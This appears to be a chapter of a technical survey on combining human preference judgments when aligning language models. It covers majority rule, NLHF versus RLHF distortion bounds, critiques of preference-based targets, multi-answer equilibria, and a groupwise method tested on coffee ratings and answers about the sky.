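The case for majority rule is stronger still when one answer is correct. Suppose 101 raters judge a factual question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a rater picked at random. Xiao and colleagues therefore want a policy to match people's preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Matching preferences can also be unsafe, because if 2% of raters prefer a response that helps someone commit a crime, a proportional policy gives that response 2% of the time.

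### The case against it

These arguments are weaker for matters of opinion. Liu and colleagues warn that a model which always gives one response can suppress minority preferences, especially when people ask it for opinions. The effect can be large because one model may answer the same question for millions of people, who would all get only the view that a slight majority of raters preferred.

The losses may also fall on the same people every time. If the 49% are a different set of people on each prompt, everyone gets the answer they prefer about half the time, but if they are always the same people, they never do. NLHF uses only the average preference on each prompt, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

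The majority view among raters may differ from the majority view among the people who will use the model. In their survey of the field, Halpern and colleagues stress that developers collect feedback from a small group and must generalise from it to a much broader population. When the vote is 51 to 49, a small bias in who becomes a rater is enough to reverse the policy.

The case for majority rule is also weaker when a compromise is available. In the 60% and 40% example, moving from A to C takes 0.2 from each member of the larger group and gives 0.8 to each member of the smaller group. A model with information about which group was asking could avoid the conflict by giving A to one group and B to the other.

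## Average satisfaction: what majority comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so two populations can vote identically even though the response with the highest average satisfaction is different in each.

### The same votes, a different best answer

Suppose each person values every response at some utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses by their own Bradley–Terry model:

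P(the person chooses x over y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y)))

The number β measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. When β = 4.6, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99% of the time. If they value x only 0.2 more than y, they choose x 72% of the time.

Here are two populations with β = 4.6:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Choose B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: 20% of people | 1 | 0 | 1% |
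| First population: the other 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 72% |
| First population: average | 0.20 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Second population: everyone | 0.50 | 0.565 | 57% |

On average, A is the better response in the first population and B is the better response in the second. If each person makes one comparison, developers see B get 57% of the votes in both cases. Asking more people would only make that estimate more precise.

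Random choices carry some information about how strongly people feel. If developers knew that everyone had the same utilities, they could infer from the 57% vote share that the utility gap was about 0.065. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. With β = 4.6, widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the better response by 41 percentage points, while widening it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 8 more. The vote share therefore gives too little weight to the 20% who care a lot.

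Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises even with two responses unless the curve is a straight line. If the chance of choosing the better response rose evenly from 50% to 100% as the gap grew from 0 to 1, B would get 48% of the vote in the first population, and developers could calculate the average gap directly from the vote share.

### Distortion

Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose because of this missing information. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method always delivers at least half of the best average.

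Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea of distortion in 2006 for elections in which voters never make random choices. In such an election, if 51% of voters value A at 0.001 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0, A wins the majority vote although B is worth almost a thousand times as much on average. The ratio grows without limit as the 51%'s value for A approaches 0, so majority rule has infinite distortion.

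Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to language models and assumed that people choose randomly, as in the two populations above. They proved that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

NLHF reaches this limit exactly. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit. Their formulas give these values:

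| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, reached by NLHF | RLHF's worst case, without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.35 | between 3.15 and 5.51 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that about 4.6 is a plausible value. At that value, NLHF always achieves at least 43% of the highest possible average satisfaction.

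The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the option they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. In the earlier example with groups of 60% and 40%, NLHF missed the compromise C because everyone chose without error. If they chose with some randomness (β = 4.6), C would beat A with 56% of the vote, and the equilibrium would always give C.

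### Why no method can guarantee more

The proof of the limit uses a case in which one good response is hidden among many poor ones. Suppose there are 100 responses and β = 4.6. Twenty percent of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.109. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly.

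Developers who collect one comparison per person see results that look like coin flips, so they can't tell from the data which response is special. Whatever method they use, it picks some response at most 1% of the time, and that response could be the special one. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.087, so the distortion is about 2.27. It approaches 2.35 as the number of responses grows and the group with strong preferences shrinks.

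A method could do better if it collected several comparisons from each person and tracked who made them, since someone who picks the special response once will probably pick it again. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to NLHF and RLHF, which pool all the comparisons.

### Why NLHF reaches the limit

The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For β = 4.6, a person's chance of choosing x over y is never more than

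0.5 + 1.15 · u(x) − 0.49 · u(y)

To see why, suppose the person values x more. The logistic curve bends downwards there, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4 = 1.15. If the person values y more, the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at gaps of −1 and 0, which has slope σ(β) − 1/2 = 0.49. The formula uses the steeper slope for u(x) and the gentler one for u(y), so it is at least as high as both lines.

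Because the formula is linear, it also holds for averages. The share of people who prefer x to y is at most 0.5 plus 1.15 times the average utility of x, minus 0.49 times the average utility of y. The same bound holds for two policies that choose responses at random.

Now compare the NLHF policy with the policy that has the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so

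0.5 ≤ 0.5 + 1.15 · U(NLHF) − 0.49 · U(best)

where U is a policy's average utility. Rearranging gives U(best) / U(NLHF) ≤ 1.15 / 0.49, which is 2.35. A policy that doesn't lose the vote to the best policy cannot be far behind it in utility.

With a KL penalty, the same argument compares the NLHF policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than the NLHF policy is. The guarantee is therefore modest when the penalty is strong. By this standard, a method that never changed the reference policy would have a distortion of 1.

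### Why RLHF can do worse

RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score, which does well against the average sampled response but may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues have to use the straight-line bound twice to relate RLHF's response to the best one, so their upper limit is a square.

Suppose β = 4.6 and people value three responses as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
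| 19% of people | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66% of people | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.094 |

Response a beats b with 50.5% of the vote and beats c with 56.8%, so NLHF always gives a. But if 96% of the responses developers sample are copies of b, the Borda scores depend almost entirely on how well each response does against b. Response c beats b with 51.3%, slightly more than a's 50.5%, so RLHF always gives c, even though the average utility of a is 2.8 times that of c.

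A KL limit can make this much worse. Suppose β = 10. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 2,200 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never gives c. The KL limit prevents training from changing that, so the policy can move freely only between a and b. Option b wins about 50 of every 100,000 comparisons with c, and a wins about 35. RLHF therefore scores b higher and almost always gives it, even though the average utility of a is about 220 times that of b. NLHF gives a, because 73% of people choose it over b in direct comparisons.

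Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in cases like this. The distortion can be unbounded when developers compare some pairs of responses far more often than others, instead of drawing the two responses independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and tests new and highly ranked models more often than the rest.

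These cases need very lopsided data. In the example with β = 10, c has to make up more than 99.9% of the sampled responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference policy gives. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion of order β, the same as NLHF up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, some loss is unavoidable, but the paper describes it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

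This narrows NLHF's advantage considerably. Developers who sample their comparisons from the reference policy avoid the worst cases, but those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses may not. NLHF needs good data too, because its guarantee assumes that developers have accurately measured the vote on every pair.

### What the worst case doesn't show

NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can still give lower average utility in some populations. Suppose β = 4.6, 20% of people value response A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.5, and the other 80% value A at 0.85, B at 1 and C at 0. B beats A with 53% of the vote and C with 81%, so NLHF always gives B, which has an average utility of 0.80. If developers compare every pair equally often, A has a higher Borda score than B (0.72 against 0.67) because it beats C with 97% of the vote. RLHF without a KL penalty therefore always gives A,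 which has an average utility of 0.88.

We can't tell from the bounds which of these populations real users resemble. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much people value different responses, which comparisons don't measure.

Like MaxMin-RLHF, these bounds depend on a common scale of utility. Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone has the same β, so the model treats a careless person with strong preferences like a careful person with weak ones. The choice of zero also matters. If we squeezed the utilities in the first population of this section into the range from 0.5 to 1 and doubled β, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio of A's average utility to B's would fall from 1.25 to 1.03.

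A high average can still hide large differences between people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, favours the equal outcome.

### Asking people for more

Developers could learn more about utilities by collecting slightly richer feedback. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each of which depends on assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

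If developers asked each person to compare A and B twice, they could tell apart the two populations that both give B 57% of the vote. Assuming each person's errors are random and independent, people in the first population give the same answer both times in 67% of cases, because many of them have fairly strong preferences. In the second population, where everyone is close to indifferent, the figure is 51%.

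In practice, people asked the same question twice would remember it and repeat their answer, so developers would have to use different pairs that test the same underlying tastes. Halpern and colleagues cite work on models in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In these models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how types of people are distributed in the population. Developers could then maximise average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure they chose.

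Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. Their answers would distinguish the two populations in the previous section that had identical pairwise votes but different favourites. Under suitable assumptions, such questions identify almost everything about how utilities vary together across the population.

Response times might help measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, without any extra questions. A person who decides quickly may have a stronger preference than one who hesitates, but developers normally discard this information. To use it, they would need to account for differences in the length of the answers and in how fast people read.

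NLHF in its current form can't use any of this, because its payoff is the pooled vote on each pair. Developers would have to change the payoff or choose a different objective. If they could estimate average utility well, they could maximise it directly and would have less need for a game.

### Are preferences the right target?

A method with a distortion of 1 would satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong goal. Their criticism applies to RLHF, NLHF and average utility.

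Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. Suppose two people prefer the same short answer to a medical question, one because it admits uncertainty and the other because it is easy to read. They may disagree about the next answer, and nobody could predict that from their first choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from values such as honesty, helpfulness and health, so an AI system has to learn about those values to know what people would want in a new situation.

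Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. A person may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. If we force them to choose, we record a preference they don't have. A 50-50 vote can therefore come from people who are indifferent, who disagree, or who find the options impossible to compare.

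The comparisons may not measure what people want for themselves. Developers often ask raters which response follows the instructions better or is less harmful. A rater can judge which response better meets such a standard without caring about the result, so adding up these judgments does not measure personal satisfaction.

A majority can also prefer something that wrongs other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most users say they would enjoy it, but in the researchers' view, copyright holders might deserve a veto no matter how many users disagree. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, a majority vote on which response is harmful will miss it. It may be better to give more weight to the people most affected by the harm, who often know more about it.

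Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as what makes a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and developers would have to be able to justify them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

### The case for keeping the game

A defender of NLHF can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence about values, though not the final goal. They also distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgments from the standard that makes an outcome right. NLHF is a rule of the first kind, and it works the same way whatever question developers ask raters. They could ask which response better respects a user's autonomy, or which better follows a principle the public has agreed on.

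The defender can add that developers need such a rule even when people agree on principles. People who all accept that an assistant should be honest and kind will still disagree about which of two answers to a grieving user better meets that standard, and developers have to combine these judgments somehow. NLHF does so without assuming that honesty and kindness can be converted into a single score, an assumption Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise in reward models. But it still needs a number for every pair of answers, so it can't represent two answers as impossible to compare.

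Rights can be added to the game as limits on what a policy may do. Gölz and colleagues' proof works for any closed set of permitted policies in which a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Both a ban on certain responses and a cap on the expected harm to a particular group meet this condition. If both players are held to the same limits, the equilibrium policy satisfies them too and keeps its guarantee relative to the best permitted policy. For example, a veto for copyright holders would then hold however many people voted against it.

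*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. They can do this if they know each person's preferences and can express them as weighted sums of features.

These replies defend the game as one part of a larger process. Someone still has to decide which questions to ask, whom to ask and which responses to ban, and the equilibrium can't correct a bad decision. If most raters miss a kind of discrimination, the policy repeats their mistake, and the game doesn't determine how much extra weight to give the people harmed by that discrimination.

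## Several answers per question: a game with more than two players

A chatbot can also offer several answers and let the user pick one. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, a model that offers both gives everyone the answer they prefer. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) ask how well this can work when there are many possible answers and the model doesn't know who is asking.

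### What a model can guarantee

Suppose a model gives k answers to a prompt and a rival gives one. A user is satisfied if they find at least one of the k answers at least as good as the rival's. Cai and Zheng look for a policy that satisfies a large share of users on average, whatever the rival's answer is.

With k answers per question, the highest share of users a model can guarantee in every population is provably k/(k + 1). With one answer that is half of users, which NLHF already achieves. With two answers it is two-thirds, and with nine it is 90%.

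A policy that picks responses completely at random also satisfies almost everyone eventually, but it may need a huge number of answers. If everyone has the same favourite among 1,000 responses, ten random picks include it only about 1% of the time. The rate k/(k + 1) doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

The guarantee also requires some variety. A policy that meets it with nine answers must sometimes include any given response that is the favourite of more than 10% of users. If it never gave that response, more than 10% of users would prefer a rival that always did.

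To see why no method can guarantee more, suppose there are m responses and every ranking of them is equally common. If the rival's answer is not among the model's k answers, a random user is equally likely to put any of the k + 1 answers first, so the rival's comes first with probability 1/(k + 1). Repeats among the model's answers only help the rival. The model avoids this loss when it happens to include the rival's answer, but it shows only k responses at a time, so at least one response appears in no more than k/m of its sets. Against a rival that gives this response, the model satisfies at most

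k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m)

of users. With two answers and 100 possible responses, the limit is 67.3%.

### Condorcet winning sets

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. They call a set of options a Condorcet winning set if no majority prefers an outside option to every member of the set. Ana, Bob and Carla have no Condorcet winner, but any two of their colours form a winning set. For example, red and blue form one because only Bob prefers green to both.

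Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 and showed that two options are not always enough. They conjectured that three always are, and this was still open in February 2026, according to *Winning in the Limit* (2026). *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) reduced the number known to always suffice from 32, which earlier work had implied, to six. Nguyen, Song and Lin (2025) reduced it to five in *A few good choices*.

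*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof for five. It starts from a lottery over the options such that, for any given option, at most 33.1% of voters prefer it to more than 66.9% of the lottery. If five options are drawn from this lottery, the chance that none of them falls in a particular voter's top 33.1%, measured by the lottery's probabilities, is at most 0.669⁵, or 13.4%. Some set of five must do at least as well as this average, so it has no option in the top 33.1% for at most 13.4% of voters. The remaining voters can prefer an outside option to all five only if that option is in their top 33.1%, which is true of at most 33.1% of voters. So at most 46.5% of voters, less than a majority, prefer the outside option to all five.

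A language model can do better than a fixed set by varying the answers it shows. For a fixed set of five, the proof guarantees only that at most 46.5% of voters prefer a rival's answer. With randomly chosen sets of five, Cai and Zheng's guarantee lowers that limit to an average of one in six (about 16.7%), because the rival has to choose its answer without knowing which set the user will see.

By choosing its set of k answers at random in a suitable way, the model can ensure that the user likes one of them at least as much as the rival's answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time. Suppose the rival had to announce its policy first. The model could then draw its k answers from the same policy. All k + 1 answers would come from one source, so the rival's would be the user's sole favourite at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. By the minimax theorem, the model can guarantee the same result when it commits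 first.

The policy from this argument is hard to train because it chooses whole sets of answers. With 1,000 possible answers, there are a billion ways to fill three places. Cai and Zheng therefore want an ordinary policy that gives one answer at a time and reaches the same rate when developers sample it k times independently.

Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that such a policy exists for populations in which everyone has a ranking. They call it a stable k-lottery, and the maximal lottery is the case k = 1. They also show that, in some populations, drawing the responses independently satisfies fewer people than choosing them together. Suppose the responses are the 24 hours of a clock. Each person has a favourite hour, ranks the next hour second and so on round the clock, and the favourites are evenly spread. A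 model that picks a random hour and offers it with the hour twelve later satisfies 77% of people against any rival. The best policy that draws the two hours independently satisfies 69%, because the two are sometimes close together.

### Why sampling the NLHF policy again may not help

In the 51 to 49 split, the NLHF policy without a KL penalty always answers A, so drawing ten samples instead of one doesn't help the 49% who prefer B. Cai and Zheng use near-ties like this to prove that no number of samples from the NLHF policy can guarantee satisfying more than slightly over half of users.

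Extra samples do help when the equilibrium mixes responses. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the NLHF policy gives each colour a third of the time. On average, one sample satisfies 67% of the three people against any rival colour, and two samples satisfy 81%.

A KL penalty can also produce varied answers, but only if the reference policy's answers are varied. In the 51 to 49 split with τ = 0.1, two samples satisfy at least 86% of users if the reference policy gives A and B equally often. If the reference policy gives A 99% of the time, the figure is 52%.

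### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng find a suitable policy by adding players to the game. Each of k + 1 players chooses a policy, and each policy gives one answer. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers its answer to all k of the others' answers:

u(π; π₁, …, π_k) = P(y is strictly better than every one of y₁, …, y_k)

Here y comes from the player's own policy π, and the other answers come from the other players' policies. The extra players exist only for training. Once developers have the equilibrium policy, they sample it k times and show the user those answers.

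The proof that this works is short:

1. All players have the same options and payoffs, and each player's payoff is linear in its own policy. Standard results then guarantee an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, π*.
2. In this equilibrium, all k + 1 answers are independent draws from π*. Each is equally likely to be the user's sole favourite, and at most one can be, so each player's payoff is at most 1/(k + 1).
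3. No player can gain by switching to another policy. Any rival answer therefore beats all k draws from π* for at most 1/(k + 1) of users.
4. The remaining users, at least k/(k + 1) of them, find one of the k answers at least as good as the rival's.

The guarantee is weaker if the rival also gives several answers. If the rival can choose its ℓ answers as a set, the same policy satisfies at least 1 − ℓ/(k + 1) of users, which is 60% with four answers against two. If the rival must draw its answers independently from one policy, Cai and Zheng prove that some policy guarantees k/(k + ℓ), or 67% in the same case.

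### Two answers and a 60 to 40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the model gives two answers. The game has three players. Write q for the probability that the equilibrium policy gives A. A player who gives A wins only if the user prefers A and both other players give B, which has probability 0.6(1 − q)². A player who gives B wins with probability 0.4q². The policy uses both answers, so they must earn the same:

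0.6(1 − q)² = 0.4q²

The solution is q ≈ 0.55. Against a rival that gives A, the only unsatisfied users are the 0.6 × 0.45² ≈ 12% who prefer A and see B twice. Against a rival that gives B, they are the 0.4 × 0.55² ≈ 12% who prefer B and see A twice. The policy therefore satisfies about 88% of users against either rival. A policy that always gives A satisfies only 60% when the rival gives B.

With k answers, the odds of A are the kth root of the odds in the population, (0.6/0.4)^(1/k), so the policy moves towards an even split as k grows:

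| Answers shown | Probability of A in each draw | Users satisfied against either rival | Guarantee for any population | Chance that all answers are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 67% | 51% |
| 3 | 53% | 94% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 52% | 98% | 83% | 6% |

The last column shows the drawback of independent sampling. About half the time, a user who is supposed to have a choice sees the same answer twice. Overall, 76% of users see the answer they prefer, whereas all of them would if the model deliberately showed one of each. For long texts, developers would have to detect when two differently worded answers have the same meaning.

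A policy can reach the guarantee without being the equilibrium. If two-thirds of people prefer A, always giving A satisfies exactly two-thirds of users in the worst case, which is all the guarantee for two answers requires. The three-player equilibrium gives A 59% of the time and satisfies 89% of users.

### When two answers are identical

These results depend on what happens when players give the same answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* counts identical answers as half a win for each player. In the 60 to 40 split, giving A then always earns 0.1 more than giving B, so both players always give A at equilibrium. In Cai and Zheng's game for populations with rankings, identical answers earn nothing, because neither is strictly better. With two players, if the other player gives A with probability q, giving A earns 0.6(1 − q) and giving B earns 0.4q, so at equilibrium each player gives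 A 60% of the time and B 40%. This tie rule is therefore enough to produce a mixture without a third player.

Cai and Zheng's result about resampling the NLHF policy holds only under the rule that counts a tie as half. Under their own rule for rankings, the two-player equilibrium in the 51 to 49 split would mix the answers 51 to 49, and two samples would satisfy at least 87% of users.

They also consider a rule that shares the win at random among identical best answers. With three players and a 60 to 40 split, giving A then earns 0.6(1 − q) + q²/3 and giving B earns 0.4q + (1 − q)²/3. These are equal when q = 0.8. The two rules treat small minorities very differently:

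| Share of people who prefer A | Probability of A if identical answers earn nothing | Probability of A if they share the win |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% |
| 60% | 55% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 100% |

When identical answers share the win, a model trained to give two answers never gives B unless more than a third of people prefer it. This policy and the one trained under the rule that repeats earn nothing both meet the two-thirds guarantee, so developers can't use the guarantee to choose between the rules. A developer who wants smaller groups to see their preferred answer would choose the rule under which repeats earn nothing.

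Cai and Zheng also prove the guarantee for people who choose with some randomness, including those who pick each answer with a probability proportional to e^score. Under that rule, each copy of an answer can be picked separately. A user shown two copies of A and one equally good B picks A two-thirds of the time, although the second copy adds no real choice. An AI model can therefore meet the guarantee for such a population without offering any variety.

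### Why averaging over opponents is different

MNPO, the method that trains against several earlier versions of the model, also uses a game with many players. Wu and colleagues write its objective as a comparison of one answer with a whole group, but their description and update rule average the player's win rates against each opponent separately. Cai and Zheng point out that, with this averaging, the NLHF policy is still an equilibrium.

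If every opponent uses the NLHF policy, a player's average win rate against them equals its win rate against that policy, which no player can raise above one half. So no player can gain by switching to another policy, however many opponents there are.

Suppose users split 60 to 40 between A and B, and two opponents always give A. With averaging, and ties counted as half, giving A earns 0.5 and giving B earns 0.4, so the player also gives A. In Cai and Zheng's game, giving A earns nothing because the opponents already offer it, while giving B earns 0.4, so the player does better by serving the users whom the others have missed.

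MNPO's benchmark scores therefore don't test this idea, though Cai and Zheng acknowledge that training against more varied opponents can work better in practice.

### Can training find the equilibrium?

Several methods provably reach the two-player equilibrium, but Cai and Zheng say there is no general proof that self-play converges to an equilibrium when k is greater than 1. They prove that if the simplest version, gradient ascent, settles on a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium, though it might never settle on one.

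Another of their results avoids this problem by using past policies. Developers train the model with a method whose average payoff catches up with that of the best fixed policy over time. For each prompt, they pick one past version of the model at random and draw all k answers from it. This gets within ε of the guarantee after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as many updates. Developers also have to store many versions of the model, as they do when averaging in ordinary self-play.

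Cai and Zheng prove that the last policy converges in a different formulation with only two players, where one gives k answers and the other gives one. If a single draw has probability z of failing to satisfy a user, then k independent draws all fail with probability zᵏ. The share of satisfied users, 1 − zᵏ, is a concave function of the policy, so the game has a well-behaved solution that existing methods can find.

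Developers need only one model for this, even though the two players have different roles. When both players use the same policy and identical answers share the win, the payoff is k/(k + 1), whatever the policy is. A small change to the policy that raises the payoff when one player makes it must therefore lower the payoff by the same amount when the other player makes it, so one set of calculations works for both players.

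This proof covers convergence in the limit with exact updates, but gives no convergence rate. For rankings, it uses the rule that identical answers share the win, which in the 60 to 40 example leads to the policy that gives A 80% of the time. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models.

### Collecting the right judgments

The larger game also needs different data, because the payoff with three players depends on how many people prefer one response to both of the others. In the earlier example, two populations had identical pairwise votes but different favourites, so pairwise shares don't determine this number.

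Some developers already collect suitable data in the form of rankings of several responses, like those that Ouyang and colleagues used. A ranking shows which response a person liked best in any smaller set of those responses. Full rankings take effort, and Charikar, Tan and colleagues suggest asking people only for the best and worst of a set, which is enough for the voting rules they design.

### Who chooses among the answers?

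The guarantee assumes that users pick the answer they like best. Reading nine answers to every question would be tedious, and users may not be able to tell which of several medical or legal answers is right. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could choose for users based on what it knows about them, but acknowledge that it would make mistakes.

Those mistakes can cancel the benefit. In the 60 to 40 split with two answers, the user sees the same answer twice about half the time, so the second model can't help. When the answers differ, the second model has to identify the user's favourite at least 68% of the time for the system to please as many people as always giving A. A model that can predict preferences this well might be more useful for generating a suitable answer directly.

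Offering a choice is most useful when people can judge the options quickly and the choice affects only them, as with the tone of an email. It doesn't help when everyone must share one result, such as a company's public statement or a rule about which requests a chatbot refuses.

A policy trained to give several answers can also perform poorly when it gives only one. In the 60 to 40 split, one draw from the three-player equilibrium gives 51% of users the answer they prefer, compared with 60% for a policy that always gives A. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy meeting the guarantee for k answers still satisfies at least 1/(k + 1) of users when it gives a single answer. For a policy trained to give nine answers, this minimum is 10%, whereas NLHF guarantees half.

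## Coffee drinkers and competing assistants: serving groups differently

A model with information about the user can give different people different answers without making anyone choose from a list. Suppose half of a population values response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half values them the other way round. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 1/2, however it mixes the two responses, while a policy that gives each half its preferred response gives everyone a utility of 1.

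Many chatbots already have such information from a user's settings or past conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses it in a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). Developers could run NLHF separately in each group if no groups overlapped, but a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups and can get only one answer. They could also treat each combination of memberships as its own group, but five overlapping groups produce up to 32 combinations, and each further group doubles the maximum.

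### Unbeaten in every group

GLHF works on one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. Developers name the groups in advance, and each person in the training data makes one comparison. The aim is to find a policy that no fixed lottery over the responses beats on average among any group's members. When the only group is the whole population, this is the same as NLHF's aim.

Such a policy exists even when groups overlap, because it can still copy its rival. Suppose the rival's plan is known, including its lottery over responses for each group and the probability that it will challenge the policy in that group. For each person, the policy can mix the lotteries for that person's groups in proportion to those probabilities. It then gives each response as often as the rival would give it to that person, so the two tie. By the minimax theorem, some policy does at least as well without knowing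 the rival's plan.

The algorithm finds this policy by keeping a "specialist" for each group, which consists of a lottery over the responses and a weight. All specialists start with the reference lottery and equal weights. For each person in the training data, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It mixes the lotteries of the person's groups, giving more influence to specialists with larger weights.
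2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the person to choose.
3. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the mixture gave the winner 20% of the time and the loser 60%, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. An unlikely response gains more from a win, and the mixture's own average score is always zero.
4. In each of the person's groups, it moves the specialist's lottery towards the winner, and raises the specialist's weight if its lottery scored above zero.

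The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds, which means storing only a short list of numbers per group for each round.

### Data and guarantees

Brodkey and colleagues prove a limit on how far any lottery can beat the policy within a group. With high probability, its majority margin is at most

8√x + 8x, where x = R · H / (T · p)

T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of the population. R is the number of responses minus one or, if developers choose pairs at random, the number of possible pairs. H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With six groups and 3,000 comparisons, doubling the number of groups raises the data needed by about 15%, while halving the smallest group's share doubles the data needed.

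With enough data, each group gets the same worst-case distortion bound that NLHF gives the whole population (2.35 when β = 4.6), measured against the best single lottery for that group. MaxMin-RLHF instead raises the lowest group's reward without accounting for how well each group could have done. No method can improve on the bound if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. Suppose a group's best lottery gives its members an average utility of 0.85, and they would average 0.90 if each got their own favourite. With plentiful data and β = 4.6, GLHF loses at most 1.35 times that 0.05 gap, so the group gets at least 0.78. The general bound guarantees only 0.36. If all the members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1.

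Good results in every group don't guarantee an equally good result overall. Suppose three equally common types of people all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A to type 2 and B to everyone else averages 1/2 in both groups but 1/3 in the population, because both groups count the same satisfied people. Developers can avoid this by adding a group that contains everyone.

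### Four coffees and six answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. One group included everyone, and the other five were people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

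The researchers treated the ratings as utilities but showed the algorithm only one comparison per person, in which the coffee that person rated higher won. A KL limit prevented any policy from giving one coffee more than about 73% of the time. They trained on 90% of the people and measured distortion on the rest, repeating this with many splits.

A parallel study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas, and the researchers combined its ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents. They used 167 of these to choose the groups and the other 1,497 for the experiment. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over runs:

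| | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF served its worst-off group less well than picking coffees at random. It favoured the coffees that most people preferred, while older people, women and people with little expertise tended to prefer others. GLHF's advantage came mainly from using information about the groups, since the same algorithm with a single group did little better than NLHF. The gain across the whole population was small, with a distortion of 0.992 for GLHF and 1.005 for NLHF. GLHF's distortion can fall below 1 because, unlike the benchmark, GLHF can vary its lottery between people.

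The results held up when the researchers made people's choices noisier. With β = 4, the worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

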